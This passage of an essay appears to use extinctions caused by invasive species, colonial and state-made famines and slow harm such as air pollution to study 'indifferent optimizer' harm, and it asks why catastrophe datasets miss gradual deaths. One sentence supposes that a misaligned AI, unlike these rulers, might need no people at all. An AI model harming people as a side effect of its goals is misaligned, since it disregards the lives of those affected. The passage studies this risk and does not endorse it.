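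Fitting such a curve to extinctions would be harder. Several invaders often contribute to one extinction, so researchers would have to decide how much of it to attribute to each. The number of native species on an island also limits the damage any one arrival can do there. The fungus had no such limit, since amphibians live on every continent except Antarctica. A forecaster in 1970 who averaged the damage from all earlier wildlife diseases would have found nothing on that scale.

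### Can the harm be undone?

In 2019 a team on Lord Howe Island spread poisoned bait across the island to kill the descendants of the Makambo's rats. Two living rats turned up in 2021, and the team resumed trapping and baiting. The Lord Howe woodhen, a flightless bird that conservationists had saved from extinction decades earlier, has since increased from a few hundred to more than a thousand.

In 2022 Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates on 998 islands over about a century, and 88 per cent had succeeded. Holly Jones and colleagues estimated in 2016 that such programmes had benefited 236 native animal species on 181 islands and harmed only seven. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* predicts that controlling or eradicating the right introduced mammals could prevent between 41 and 75 per cent of future losses of threatened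 vertebrates on islands.

An eradication has to kill every member of the invasive species. On Henderson Island in the South Pacific, a poisoning campaign in 2011 killed all but about 60 to 80 of at least 50,000 rats, and the population returned to its earlier size within a few years. Eradication is also harder on islands that are larger or have more residents. The largest completed rat eradication was on South Georgia, an island near Antarctica with no permanent residents. On Guam, crews have dropped dead mice containing paracetamol, which is poisonous to brown tree snakes, but this has only reduced snake numbers in some areas.

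Eradicating an invasive species cannot bring back the species it drove extinct. The Guam rail can return only because some birds were in captivity. Biologists released rails on the nearby islands of Rota and Cocos, and in 2019 the IUCN moved the species from "extinct in the wild" to "critically endangered".

Diseases are harder to remove than rats. In 2015 Jaime Bosch and colleagues reported clearing the fungus from ponds on Mallorca by treating toad tadpoles with an antifungal drug and disinfecting the surroundings. This took several attempts, even though the ponds were few and small and the midwife toad was the only amphibian in them. Nobody has a comparable method for a rainforest with dozens of frog species, where any untreated frog could bring the infection back.

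## When have rulers caused mass death among people while pursuing other goals?

Several rulers have pursued revenue, industry or victory in war while millions of their subjects died, even though they taxed those subjects and depended on their work. The merchants and soldiers who spread rats and snakes, by contrast, seldom thought about the birds of distant islands.

In *Famine Crimes in International Law*, the lawyer David Marcus (2003) coined the word "faminogenic" for government conduct that creates a famine or helps to create one. He ranked this conduct in four degrees by how deliberate it is. The last column of the table gives the nearest category of harm.

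| Degree | Marcus's description | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| First: deliberate | Governments "deliberately use hunger as a tool of extermination" | Targeted attack |
| Second: reckless | Governments cause famine by their policies and persist "despite learning that they are causing mass starvation" | Indifferent optimizer |
| Third: indifferent | Governments "impervious to the fate of their populations" ignore hunger that they could arguably relieve | Neglect of a harm that began elsewhere |
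| Fourth: incompetent | Governments are "unable to respond effectively to their citizens' needs" | Failure, with no harmful project |

Marcus calls a government indifferent when it ignores a food crisis. A ruler who takes grain to pay for factories and carries on as people starve is reckless under his classification. The reckless ruler is more like an indifferent optimizer, because the harm comes from pursuing a goal effectively.

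Marcus proposed that international law recognise only deliberate and reckless famines as crimes. His definition of a deliberate famine is not quite consistent. It covers anyone who "knowingly" creates conditions that starve many people, but he adds that such a person is determined to exterminate a population. An official who wants only the grain, but knows that his quota will kill people, meets the definition without having that determination. Scholars of comparative politics took up the proposal more than lawyers did, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Social theory of genocidal starvation* (2025).

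*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 85 catastrophes, of which 28 are famines and another six are forced labour, so the ranking applies to a large part of recorded mass death.

### Rubber quotas in the Congo Free State

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He wanted an empire and had to find the money for it. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, explains that the state had little capital beyond the king's own, and that the treaty recognising it at first barred it from charging import duties. Roes sees Leopold's aims as mainly political, since he spent heavily on expeditions to the Nile and on grand buildings at home. Leopold had no reason to want the Congolese dead, because he relied on their labour for revenue.

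Air-filled tyres set off a rubber boom in the 1890s, and wild rubber vines grew in the Congo's forests. Leopold declared the land and its raw materials state property and leased large areas to private companies. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero) describes the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, in which Leopold held a majority stake. Their agents counted the men in each village and demanded a tax of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Men around Baringa, in the Abir concession, spent about 10 days of every 14 in the forest collecting it.

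The agents earned more when they collected more rubber. They posted armed sentries in the villages, usually men from other parts of the Congo, who would be more willing to use violence. A man who missed his quota risked a whipping, prison or death, and sentries could hold his relatives hostage until he met it. In July 1902 the companies' men imprisoned 44 chiefs from the villages around one post. To keep soldiers from wasting ammunition, officers required them to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used.

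Hunger and disease probably killed more people than bullets did. Men in the forest could not tend their fields, so harvests shrank. Their villages also had to feed the company's posts, and sentries took the livestock. Malnourished people were more likely to die of sleeping sickness, which was spreading at the time. Military columns, short of supplies, also raided villages for food.

Leopold's government encouraged the violence while objecting to it in principle. By 1905 it could not claim ignorance, because the British consul Roger Casement had published survivors' testimony and Leopold's own commission had confirmed much of it. In 1908 his staff in Brussels spent eight days burning the colony's archives, according to Understanding Slavery's *Colonisation and changes to Africa*.

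The best-known estimate of the toll is 10 million deaths between 1880 and 1920, about half the population. It depends on a guess about how many people lived there at the start, since nobody took a census until the 1920s. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley estimated 27 million, but Kivilu (1974) points out that he had extrapolated from about 806,000 people. Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, worked backwards from 1955 to 1885 using later data on age and sex. According to a summary quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, he estimated 10.5 to 15 million people in 1885 and about 10 million in the 1920s. That would be a fall of between half a million and five million.

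A fall in population can be smaller than the number of deaths, because births replace some of the dead, or larger, because some of the missing people were never born. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation to infertility caused by disease. The period from 1880 to 1920 also extends 12 years past the end of Leopold's rule and includes the influenza pandemic of 1918. Lowes and Montero at one point attribute all 10 million deaths to the methods of rubber collection, which is more than the evidence supports. Even the lowest estimates are consistent with hundreds of thousands of deaths.

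### Grain levies in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. Much of it relied on grain, which the state took from the villages to feed city workers, exchange abroad for industrial equipment and build up reserves. The state had already abolished private farms and banned private trade in food, so villagers depended on what it left them. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, most of them in the countryside.

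China still had enough food to prevent the famine. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that the 1959 harvest left rural people an average of 2,329 calories a day after the state had taken its share. They estimate that people needed 804 to survive, which looks low, but the average also exceeded the 1,871 they allow for heavy labour and healthy children. Official data may overstate the harvest, though the state would have had to take three to four times as much as it reported to bring the average below survival level. The famine must therefore have come from differences in how much food people had in different places.

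Meng and colleagues found that more people died in the provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years. They attribute this to the levy, which planners set in advance by estimating each region's harvest, leaving the villagers enough to keep working and claiming the rest. Planners could not easily change the levy when the harvest fell short. The table gives an invented example of two counties with equal populations, where a person needs 130 kilograms of grain a year to survive.

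| Kilograms of grain per person | Productive county | Poor county |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest that planners expect | 400 | 250 |
| Levy that they fix in advance | 200 | 50 |
| Actual harvest, 20% lower | 320 | 200 |
| Grain left to eat | 120 | 150 |

People in the productive county starve even though they grew more food and the two counties together kept an average of 135 kilograms, which is enough to survive. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16 per cent to the political radicalism of provincial leaders.

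Local officials who wanted to look successful made the error larger by exaggerating their harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes and later cut the figure to 200 million. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and began a purge of supposed rightists, after which it was dangerous for officials to report shortages. That year the state's share of the harvest rose by more than a quarter, while production per person fell by 15 per cent. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when most of the victims were already dead.

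By Marcus's ranking, this was reckless, at least from 1959 onwards. The grain levy harmed peasants as a means to an end, since the state wanted what they grew. But their deaths did nothing for industry and damaged the next harvest, because survivors had eaten the seed and were too weak to farm properly. Similarly, passenger pigeon hunters wanted each bird but lost their trade when the species died out.

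Estimates of the toll differ partly because many deaths went unregistered and researchers have to assume how many people would have died anyway. China had about 650 million people, so assuming one more normal death per 1,000 people each year lowers the three-year toll by about two million. The estimate of 45 million comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who used Communist Party archives. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda objected that Dikötter had assumed an implausibly low normal death rate.

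### War priorities in Bengal

In 1943 Bengal was a province of British India, and its rulers were trying to win a war. Japan had conquered Burma the previous year, cutting off Burmese rice and bringing the front close to Bengal. British officials feared an invasion, so they removed rice from coastal districts and confiscated or destroyed tens of thousands of boats that the Japanese might have used. Fishermen and river traders lost their livelihoods. In October 1942 a cyclone struck the coast, and a fungal disease attacked the winter rice crop.

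Military spending was pushing up prices throughout India, and other provinces restricted grain exports. In Calcutta the wholesale price of rice rose from about 13 rupees a maund (37 kilograms) in December 1942 to more than 30 by May 1943. The authorities and employers supplied cheap food to the city's factory, railway and dock workers, whom the war effort needed, but not to landless labourers in the villages.

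The economist Amartya Sen saw the Bengal famine of 1943 as a child. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981) he argued that people starve when they lose the ability to obtain food, which can happen without any great shortage. He used the word "entitlement" for the goods that a person can legally get by farming, working, trading or claiming them from the state. Suppose a labourer's daily wage buys 3 kilograms of rice. If the price triples and the wage stays the same, it buys only 1 kilogram, however much rice the merchants hold. Using official statistics, Sen calculated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5 per cent below the average for the previous five years and 13 per cent above the 1941 supply, when there was no famine.

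His critics doubted the statistics. Peter Bowbrick argued in the 1980s that the official crop figures were too unreliable to rule out a serious shortage. The historian Mark Tauger later used yields from rice research stations to argue that the fungal disease had devastated the crop. Ó Gráda pointed out that when the authorities searched for hoarded rice in 1943, they found little. A government could have fed people by releasing large hoards, but if there were none, Bengal needed imports, and the shipping decisions of Winston Churchill's war cabinet in London mattered more.

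The British war cabinet knew that people in Bengal were starving. In the summer of 1943 Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, and the viceroy, Lord Linlithgow, asked for large grain shipments. The cabinet granted a fraction of them, giving priority to military operations and to food stocks in Britain. Some historians, including Madhusree Mukerjee, emphasise Churchill's contempt for Indians, while others emphasise the shortage of ships, but neither explanation requires that anyone wanted Bengalis to die.

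An official inquiry estimated that 1.5 million people died in the Bengal famine, while Sen put the toll at about 3 million and later demographic studies at around 2 million. Death records were incomplete because many of the village watchmen responsible for reporting deaths died or left their posts. The total also depends on when researchers stop counting, because malaria and other diseases went on killing weakened people after the harvest of late 1943.

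Of the three cases, Bengal comes closest to harm as a pure side effect. The British did not want the labour or possessions of the villagers who died, and the war would have gone just as well if those villagers had lived elsewhere.

### Was the Soviet famine a failed policy or an attack?

Joseph Stalin's government also financed industry with grain. From late 1929 it forced peasants onto collective farms, and it took their grain for the cities, export and state reserves. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) gives a range of 5 to 10.8 million deaths for the famine that followed, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine. Marcus writes of five to eleven million Ukrainian deaths, which is roughly the range for the entire Soviet Union. He also says hunger was largely unknown across the border in Russia, but subtracting deaths in the other republics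 from a total of seven million leaves 1.6 to 3.4 million in Russia.

Historians who attribute the famine to failed policy note that nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. People also starved in Russia and in Kazakhstan, where between 1 and 1.5 million died. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argued that Ukraine suffered more because it was a major farming region and had bad weather. Stalin also reduced the 1932 grain targets when the harvest was disappointing.

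Markevich and colleagues tested this explanation with data from 19 provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. They estimate that Ukraine harvested 9.1 million tonnes of grain in 1932 and that the state took 4.2 million. This left rural people 0.5 kilograms each per day, when they needed about 0.78 kilograms. If the state had taken none, they would have had 1.01 kilograms. The other republics could have fed themselves without Ukrainian grain.

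They then compared provinces with the same harvest per person and found that more people died where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population. They estimated that an entirely Ukrainian province would have 51 more deaths per 1,000 people than one with no Ukrainians. The pattern also held among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, while other minorities died at about the same rate as Russians. Once the researchers accounted for the Ukrainian share of the population, the size of the harvest made no difference to mortality, which counts against Davies and Wheatcroft's explanation.

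Similarly, when two provinces had equal harvests, the state took more grain from the more Ukrainian one, and this accounts for about half of the extra mortality. The targets planners published in 1928 already had this bias, so it can't have been only a response to resistance in 1932. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths in Ukraine would have been 92 per cent lower.

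Nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, so the researchers had to infer them from the ethnic make-up of each province. This correlation could mislead if Ukrainian areas differed in some way the researchers did not measure, but the same pattern appears among smaller districts within provinces, which makes that less likely. The data can show who suffered most, but not what Stalin wanted. Markevich and colleagues tentatively suggest that the regime needed to control agriculture, and that Ukrainians were the largest group in the most productive regions and resisted especially strongly.

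If that motive is right, the state wanted both to take Ukrainian peasants' grain and to break their capacity to resist, so its treatment of them was not merely a side effect. Marcus thought recklessness was the most generous description of the state's conduct and agreed with historians who call the famine deliberate. The evidence from Ukraine now strongly favours targeting, although it does not establish whether Stalin wanted people to die or only to submit. Markevich and colleagues left out Kazakhstan because they lacked reliable mortality data, so their results do not settle what happened there.

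There is a similar dispute about Ireland in the 1840s. A disease destroyed the potato crop from 1845, about a million people died and at least as many emigrated. The British government, committed to free trade and low spending, let grain exports continue and in 1847 shifted the cost of relief to Irish property owners. Irish nationalists accused it of deliberate murder. Most historians reject that charge but disagree about how far officials welcomed the famine as a chance to clear small farms. Because landlords had to pay the relief tax for their poorest tenants, many evicted them.

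### From neglect to coercion

People resist rulers who want only grain or rubber by hiding food, stealing it or leaving. The rulers must then choose between losing some of the grain or rubber and using force. The power company that dammed the Coosa River never faced this choice, because the river's snails could not resist.

In 1932 the Soviet government made theft from collective farms punishable by death or long imprisonment, and courts sentenced 125,000 people within about a year, many for taking an ear of corn. Officials punished villages that missed their grain targets by seizing other foods and stopping deliveries of goods. In January 1933 Moscow closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus so that peasants could not leave to look for food. In May Stalin wrote to the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov that the peasants were waging a "silent war" against the state. In the villages, anyone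 who did not look starved aroused suspicion.

China's government also kept peasants from leaving and carried out campaigns against people who hid grain. Inflated targets explain part of the cruelty. In the invented example above, planners expected 400 kilograms per person and the productive county harvested 320. An official who trusted the plan would conclude that the villagers had hidden 80 kilograms, and the more they truthfully denied it, the more defiant they would seem. A forecasting error can therefore lead a ruler to treat victims as enemies even if he did not dislike them before.

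In the Congo, the companies relied on force to meet their quotas from the start because they had too few people to supervise men scattered through the forest. When villages repeatedly fell short, soldiers burned their crops, which made the next quota harder to meet.

Bengal had less of this violence. Landless labourers had no rice for the government to seize, and it did not need to keep them in their villages. It used force mainly when their movements affected its priorities. In the autumn of 1943, police rounded up starving migrants on the streets of Calcutta and sent them to camps outside the city.

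The escape test gives a different result once coercion begins. Soviet planners in 1930 would have lost nothing if the peasants had handed over the grain and found plenty to eat elsewhere, but in 1933 their border guards were turning back people looking for food. People harmed as a side effect can thus become targets by trying to survive, most likely when they hold something the ruler wants or go somewhere the ruler wants to protect.

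### What stopped rulers from letting people die

Knowing about a famine was seldom enough to make rulers relieve it. In July 1932 the Soviet leadership received reports of a critical food situation, and in August Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, warned of a real risk of famine. When a Ukrainian party secretary reported hunger, Stalin told him he was a good storyteller and should join the Writers' Union. Publicity had more effect in Bengal. The Calcutta newspaper The Statesman published photographs of the dying in August 1943, despite official pressure, and a new viceroy, Lord Wavell, sent the army to distribute food that autumn. Newspapers and voters in Britain could embarrass Wavell's government, but Stalin did not face that risk.

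Outside pressure helped end the rubber regime. Missionaries and some of Leopold's own employees smuggled out evidence, which campaigners used to win over politicians in Britain and the United States. Leopold was vulnerable to foreign opinion because he owed his colony to the consent of other European powers. The companies Abir and Anversoise left in 1906, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. But the vines in the upper Congo basin were nearly exhausted by 1905, so the companies were already losing their reason to stay.

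**The need for living workers** should have protected people in all the extraction regimes. Soviet and Chinese planners both meant to leave peasants enough food to work, but they set the levies too high and did not correct them in time. The same need probably contributed to China's change of course. From the summer of 1960 the government sent workers back to the villages and relaxed its controls on farming. In 1961 it moved large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tonnes of reserves and becoming a net importer. The levy fell from almost 30 per cent of production in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. The regime also depended on the peasants as its main base of political support.

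In the Congo this protection was weaker, because the people who gave the orders did not bear the long-term consequences. The companies' contracts ran for 30 and 50 years, which should have encouraged them to keep the population alive and the vines healthy. But their agents earned money from each month's rubber and could go home before the workers ran out. Later Belgian colonists did worry about losing their labour, and *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité* (Sanderson, 2000) finds that fears of depopulation run through their writing on the subject.

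Sen emphasised political voice as a protection against famine. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning multiparty democracy. In his view, famines are cheap to prevent because they usually affect a small share of the population, and a government can restore lost incomes through public works. Elections and a free press give it a reason to do so. India had regular famines under British rule but has had none on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine since independence, despite severe droughts. Marcus contrasts Botswana, a democracy that avoided famine through chronic drought, with Sudan, which has better soil and weather but has suffered repeated famines. Botswana also had diamond revenues to pay for relief, so democracy doesn't fully explain the difference.

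The political scientist Olivier Rubin argued in 2009 that Sen's rule has exceptions, and pointed to Bihar in India in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these governments were not functioning democracies, or that too few people died to count as a famine, but both replies risk making Sen's claim true by definition. China has had no famine since 1961 despite having no competitive elections, so democracy is not the only way to prevent famine. Sen's claim still holds as a strong tendency, and no established democracy has let millions of its own voters starve.

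Sen recognised that democracy does much less about ordinary hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate, which was higher than China's, was causing about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. A famine makes news and can lose a government an election, but chronic malnutrition seldom does either. Bengal is consistent with his claim about famine, because its people could not vote out the war cabinet in London. Ireland is a harder case because it had seats in the British Parliament, though very few of the people who starved could vote and Irish members were a minority.

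These protections depend on rulers needing somebody, though not always the victims. Planners needed peasants to grow grain, elected governments need votes, and Leopold needed the consent of foreign powers. Reporting helps only when the ruler cares about the people in danger or answers to someone who does. In Bengal, the rice went to dock workers, who were essential to the war effort, rather than to landless labourers, who were not. All of these rulers needed some people, but a misaligned AI might not.

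Rulers can also come to need their subjects less. After the Soviet famine, grain production recovered much sooner than the population. Markevich and colleagues found evidence that the government had sent more tractors to make up for the lost labour.

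## Why do records of catastrophes miss slow side-effect harm?

The famines in Bengal and China appear on lists of catastrophes because each has a name, a place and rough dates, even though historians disagree about how many people died. Some harm has no such boundaries. Coal smoke had been killing Londoners for centuries before still, foggy weather trapped it over the city from 5 to 9 December 1952. Registrars recorded thousands more deaths than usual, and the Great Smog became a famous disaster. Officials first estimated about 4,000 deaths, but in 2001 researchers put the toll at about 12,000 by counting the excess deaths in the following weeks, which officials had blamed on influenza. Lists of catastrophes leave out the Londoners whom smoke killed a few at a time in ordinary winters, because their deaths were not part of any single event.

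An event-based record counts harm only when it forms a bounded event above some size. This works well for earthquakes, which begin and end. Harm from an indifferent optimizer often lasts as long as the activity that causes it, so it can kill millions of people without producing an entry.

### How an event enters a dataset

Researchers at the University of Louvain in Belgium have kept the Emergency Events Database, EM-DAT, since 1988. Under its *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to a call for international assistance or a declaration of emergency. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues report in *EM-DAT*, the team's account of the database, that staff publish an entry only when they have two separate sources. The archive for 1900 to 2023 holds 26,368 disasters.

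An entry also needs a start year and a cause. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as "an unforeseen and often sudden event", but staff can leave the month and day blank for droughts and other disasters that develop gradually (EM-DAT, 2023). The cause must be a natural hazard or an accident, which rules out wars and attacks, and the database has never covered pandemics.

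Recording a disaster under a single cause can hide an optimizer's part in the harm. EM-DAT classifies disasters by the hazard that triggered them, and its staff moved most famines into the drought category. Lists of the deadliest droughts based on EM-DAT have included the 1943 Bengal famine, with 1.9 million deaths, although wartime policy did more to cause it than lack of rain. Someone using such a list would take the famine for a natural disaster.

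The size threshold also excludes deaths that occur in small numbers. A bus crash that kills ten people qualifies, and transport accidents are the most common technological disasters in the database. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, but nearly all of them die in crashes that kill only one or two people, which the database does not record. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of a village of 90 people where lightning kills nine. Although a tenth of the village has died, the disaster does not qualify unless somebody declares an emergency or calls for international aid.

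War datasets have similar rules. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts an armed conflict when two parties, at least one of them a government, fight over territory or control of the government and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It calls the conflict a war in any year with at least 1,000 battle deaths, and treats it as over when yearly deaths fall below 25. A rebellion that killed 24 people a year for 42 years would therefore never enter the data, although it would have killed more people than some wars.

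Pettersson's (2026) *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* counts a death as battle-related only if it results directly from combat. This includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombing but excludes people who die of starvation or disease because of the war. A separate UCDP category covers the deliberate killing of civilians with weapons. Neither category would have included the villagers who starved in Bengal.

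### Steinhardt's 85 catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, on his blog Bounded Regret, examines how often disasters kill a noticeable share of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and kept every event that killed at least 0.1 per cent of the people alive when it began. He left out genocides because war tolls often include them already, and technological disasters because they killed far fewer people.

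He listed 85 events, 80 of them from the past two thousand years. The full list consists of 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in 19th-century China appears twice, as a war and as a famine. A stricter list of events that killed at least 1 per cent of humanity in less than a decade has 17 entries: 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics.

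| Record | Minimum size | Time condition | Accepted causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT | 10 deaths, 100 people affected, or an appeal or emergency | A start year | Natural hazards and accidents |
| UCDP armed conflicts | 25 battle-related deaths | Within one calendar year | Fighting that involves a government |
| Steinhardt's full list | 0.1% of humanity | None | War, famine, epidemic, forced labour, natural disaster |
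| Steinhardt's strict list | 1% of humanity | Less than a decade | The same five |

The strict list excludes every case of forced labour. Leopold's rule in the Congo lasted 23 years, which is too long to qualify whatever the death toll. A threshold can also make an event's inclusion depend on a dispute between historians. About 3 billion people were alive in 1959, so China's famine had to kill about 30 million to reach 1 per cent, and estimates of its toll fall on both sides of that figure.

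Eleven of the 17 strict catastrophes happened after 1500, or about two per century. Steinhardt found that the number of catastrophes per year that kill at least a share r of humanity is roughly k/r, and his figures imply that k is about 0.0002. Catastrophes that kill at least 10 per cent should then occur about once every 500 years, which gives a 5 per cent chance of one in the next 25 years.

The rule also implies an average loss, which Steinhardt did not calculate. A catastrophe ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, so events in each tenfold range of sizes kill the same number of people in the long run. Events that kill between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity cause an average loss of k × ln(10), or about 0.046 per cent of humanity a year. Events that kill between 10 per cent and everyone add the same amount, which brings the average to about 0.09 per cent a year, although in most years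 such events kill no one.

The rule rests on few events, and Steinhardt warned that the record behind it is incomplete. Catastrophes of every kind seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines follow this pattern, although better technology should have made them rarer, so he thought it very likely that the increases came from better recording. He suspected the same of an apparent surge between 1850 and 1950. The rule also predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1 per cent, but he counted only 0.08. He suggested that either the rule does not hold at that size or many of the smaller events are missing from the record. Delforge and colleagues report a similar problem in EM-DAT, where the rise in disasters from the 1960s to the 2000s was largely due to better reporting of those with few deaths.

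These warnings are about events that nobody recorded. Better archives could fill that gap, but even a complete list of events would leave out harm too gradual to count as an event.

### A loss that never reaches the threshold

Suppose some process kills 0.05 per cent of the population every year, or 4 million people in a world of 8 billion. After ten years it has killed 0.5 per cent, half the strict list's threshold, and no later decade will be worse. If we ignore births, after a century it has killed 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9 per cent. Steinhardt's rule implies that a sudden catastrophe of about that size happens once in 250 years.

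| Killed each year | Killed in a decade | Reaches 1% in a decade? | Killed in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | No | 1.0% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | No | 4.9% |
| 0.10% | 0.996% | No | 9.5% |
| 0.20% | 2.0% | Yes | 18.1% |

A process can therefore kill almost a tenth of humanity in a century without qualifying. Steinhardt's full list has no time limit, so the process would meet its criterion within a few years. But it would still be missing from the list unless somebody had named it and included it in one of the lists of wars, famines and other events that Steinhardt combined.

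The literary scholar Rob Nixon called this kind of harm "slow violence" in his 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*. He defined it as destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, over many years and places, and that people seldom regard as violence. His examples include toxic waste, deforestation and the poisons that armies leave behind. He argued that journalists and politicians respond to spectacular events, while the victims of slow violence are mostly poor and easy to ignore. Much of the harm he describes is a side effect, though the word "violence" suggests an attack.

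### Air pollution

Polluted air is one of the best-measured slow causes of death. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air* (2025) attributes 7.9 million deaths in 2023 to air pollution, about one in eight worldwide. Outdoor fine particles account for 4.9 million, smoke from household fuels for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000. These figures add up to more than 7.9 million because some people breathe more than one kind of pollution. EM-DAT recorded about 86,000 deaths from natural hazards that year, and UCDP counted about 154,000 from armed conflict and attacks on civilians.

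Epidemiologists could estimate the toll of the Great Smog as excess mortality, the number of recorded deaths minus the usual number. This method does not work for pollution that is there every year, because there is no clean year to compare with, so researchers model the deaths instead. Our World in Data's *Deaths from air pollution* (2026) explains that the model combines estimates of people's exposure with evidence of how exposure raises the risk of various diseases. That evidence comes largely from studies that follow large groups of people for years and compare death rates in cleaner and dirtier places, after allowing for differences such as smoking.

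Suppose such studies find that people in a polluted city are 1.25 times as likely to die of heart disease as they would be in clean air. The share of heart disease deaths due to pollution is then (1.25 − 1)/1.25, or 20 per cent. If 10,000 people in the city die of heart disease in a year, researchers attribute 2,000 of those deaths to pollution, since 8,000 people would have died of it in clean air. They repeat the calculation for each disease and country and add up the results.

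Nobody can identify these 2,000 people individually. Death certificates list heart attacks and strokes, and hardly ever list smoke. But in 2020 a London coroner named air pollution as a cause of the death of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old with asthma who had lived near a busy road, apparently a first for the United Kingdom. An event-based record includes only deaths with a reported cause, so it cannot include those that appear only in a statistical comparison.

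Estimates of deaths from air pollution depend on how clean researchers assume the air could be, which diseases they include and how steeply they think risk rises with exposure. ETV Bharat's *వాయు కాలుష్యంతో 84 లక్షల అకాల మరణాలు* (2026) reports a United Nations Environment Programme estimate of 8.4 million deaths for 2025 and a 2026 World Health Organization estimate of 6.6 million a year. Euronews' *Countries failing air quality targets could save 9 million lives* (2026) covers a study with a still higher estimate. Even the lowest of these is far larger than the tolls in the event-based records.

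At a constant rate, air pollution would kill about 0.8 per cent of humanity in a decade if it causes 6.6 million deaths a year, about 0.97 per cent if it causes 7.9 million and about 1.02 per cent if it causes 8.4 million. Whether it reaches Steinhardt's stricter threshold therefore depends on which estimate is right, but his record would have missed it anyway because it was not on the lists he used. That record shows an unusually calm period since about 1960, with one famine and one major war between 1950 and 2000. Yet air pollution killed about 0.1 per cent of humanity in 2023, which is close to the average yearly loss that his rule implies for all sudden catastrophes above 1 per cent.

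That comparison treats all deaths alike, although air pollution kills many old people who had fewer years left than most victims of a war or famine. The Health Effects Institute estimates that people lost 161 million healthy years to chronic diseases linked to air pollution in 2023. That is about 24 years for each of the 6.8 million deaths from those diseases, though the total also includes years that survivors spent ill. Even so, air pollution does more than shorten the lives of dying people by a few weeks.

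Some of these deaths are also not harm by an indifferent optimizer. A woman who cooks over a wood fire breathes the smoke herself and may have no other fuel, and some of the outdoor dust comes from deserts. The clearest cases are deaths from power stations, factories and traffic, because the owners and drivers would get the same electricity, goods and journeys if nobody lived downwind.

### Should slow and sudden harm share one record?

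Slow harm is worth treating separately because it leaves time to respond. London has cut deaths linked to toxic air by about 40 per cent since it introduced measures including a charge for the most polluting vehicles, according to an Imperial College London study cited in WAM's *Dirty air kills eight million deaths worldwide in 2023* (2026). In 2025 health ministers agreed on a target of halving the share of deaths due to human-made air pollution, according to the Health Effects Institute. Deaths from chronic diseases linked to polluted air rose from 5.99 million in 2000 to 6.8 million in 2023, but the world's population grew faster, so the death rate fell by about an eighth. A country that lost 1 per cent of its people in a month would have no time for such measures. It might also lose the hospitals and food supplies its survivors needed, which a country losing the same number over decades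 can keep running.

People may not act on slow harm even when they have time. Londoners had complained about coal smoke since the Middle Ages, but Parliament passed the Clean Air Act only in 1956, after the five-day smog. María Neira, a former WHO official quoted by WAM, blames a lack of political will for the remaining pollution and points to resistance from the fossil fuel and transport industries. Some slow harm also goes unnoticed until it is too late, as with the frog fungus and with species that assessors declared extinct only decades after the last sighting.

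A different objection is that combining the two kinds of harm would make good statistics worse. Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch, in *Monitoring Trends in Global Combat* (2005), complained that writers often compare different wars using figures that don't measure the same thing. Battle deaths fell over most of the period from 1946 to 2002, but anyone who compared battle deaths in an old war with all deaths in a recent one, including those from disease and hunger, could easily mistake the decline for a rise.

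Totals of indirect deaths are also much less certain than counts of battle deaths. The International Rescue Committee estimated from household surveys that war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had caused 5.4 million excess deaths between 1998 and 2007, nearly all from disease and hunger. It assumed that 1.5 people in every 1,000 would have died each month without the war. Researchers at the Human Security Report Project argued that 2 was more realistic, which alone cut the estimate for the last six years of that period from about 2.8 million to less than 900,000. UCDP has to verify each battle death, so its totals are probably too low, but changing one assumption does not shift them by millions.

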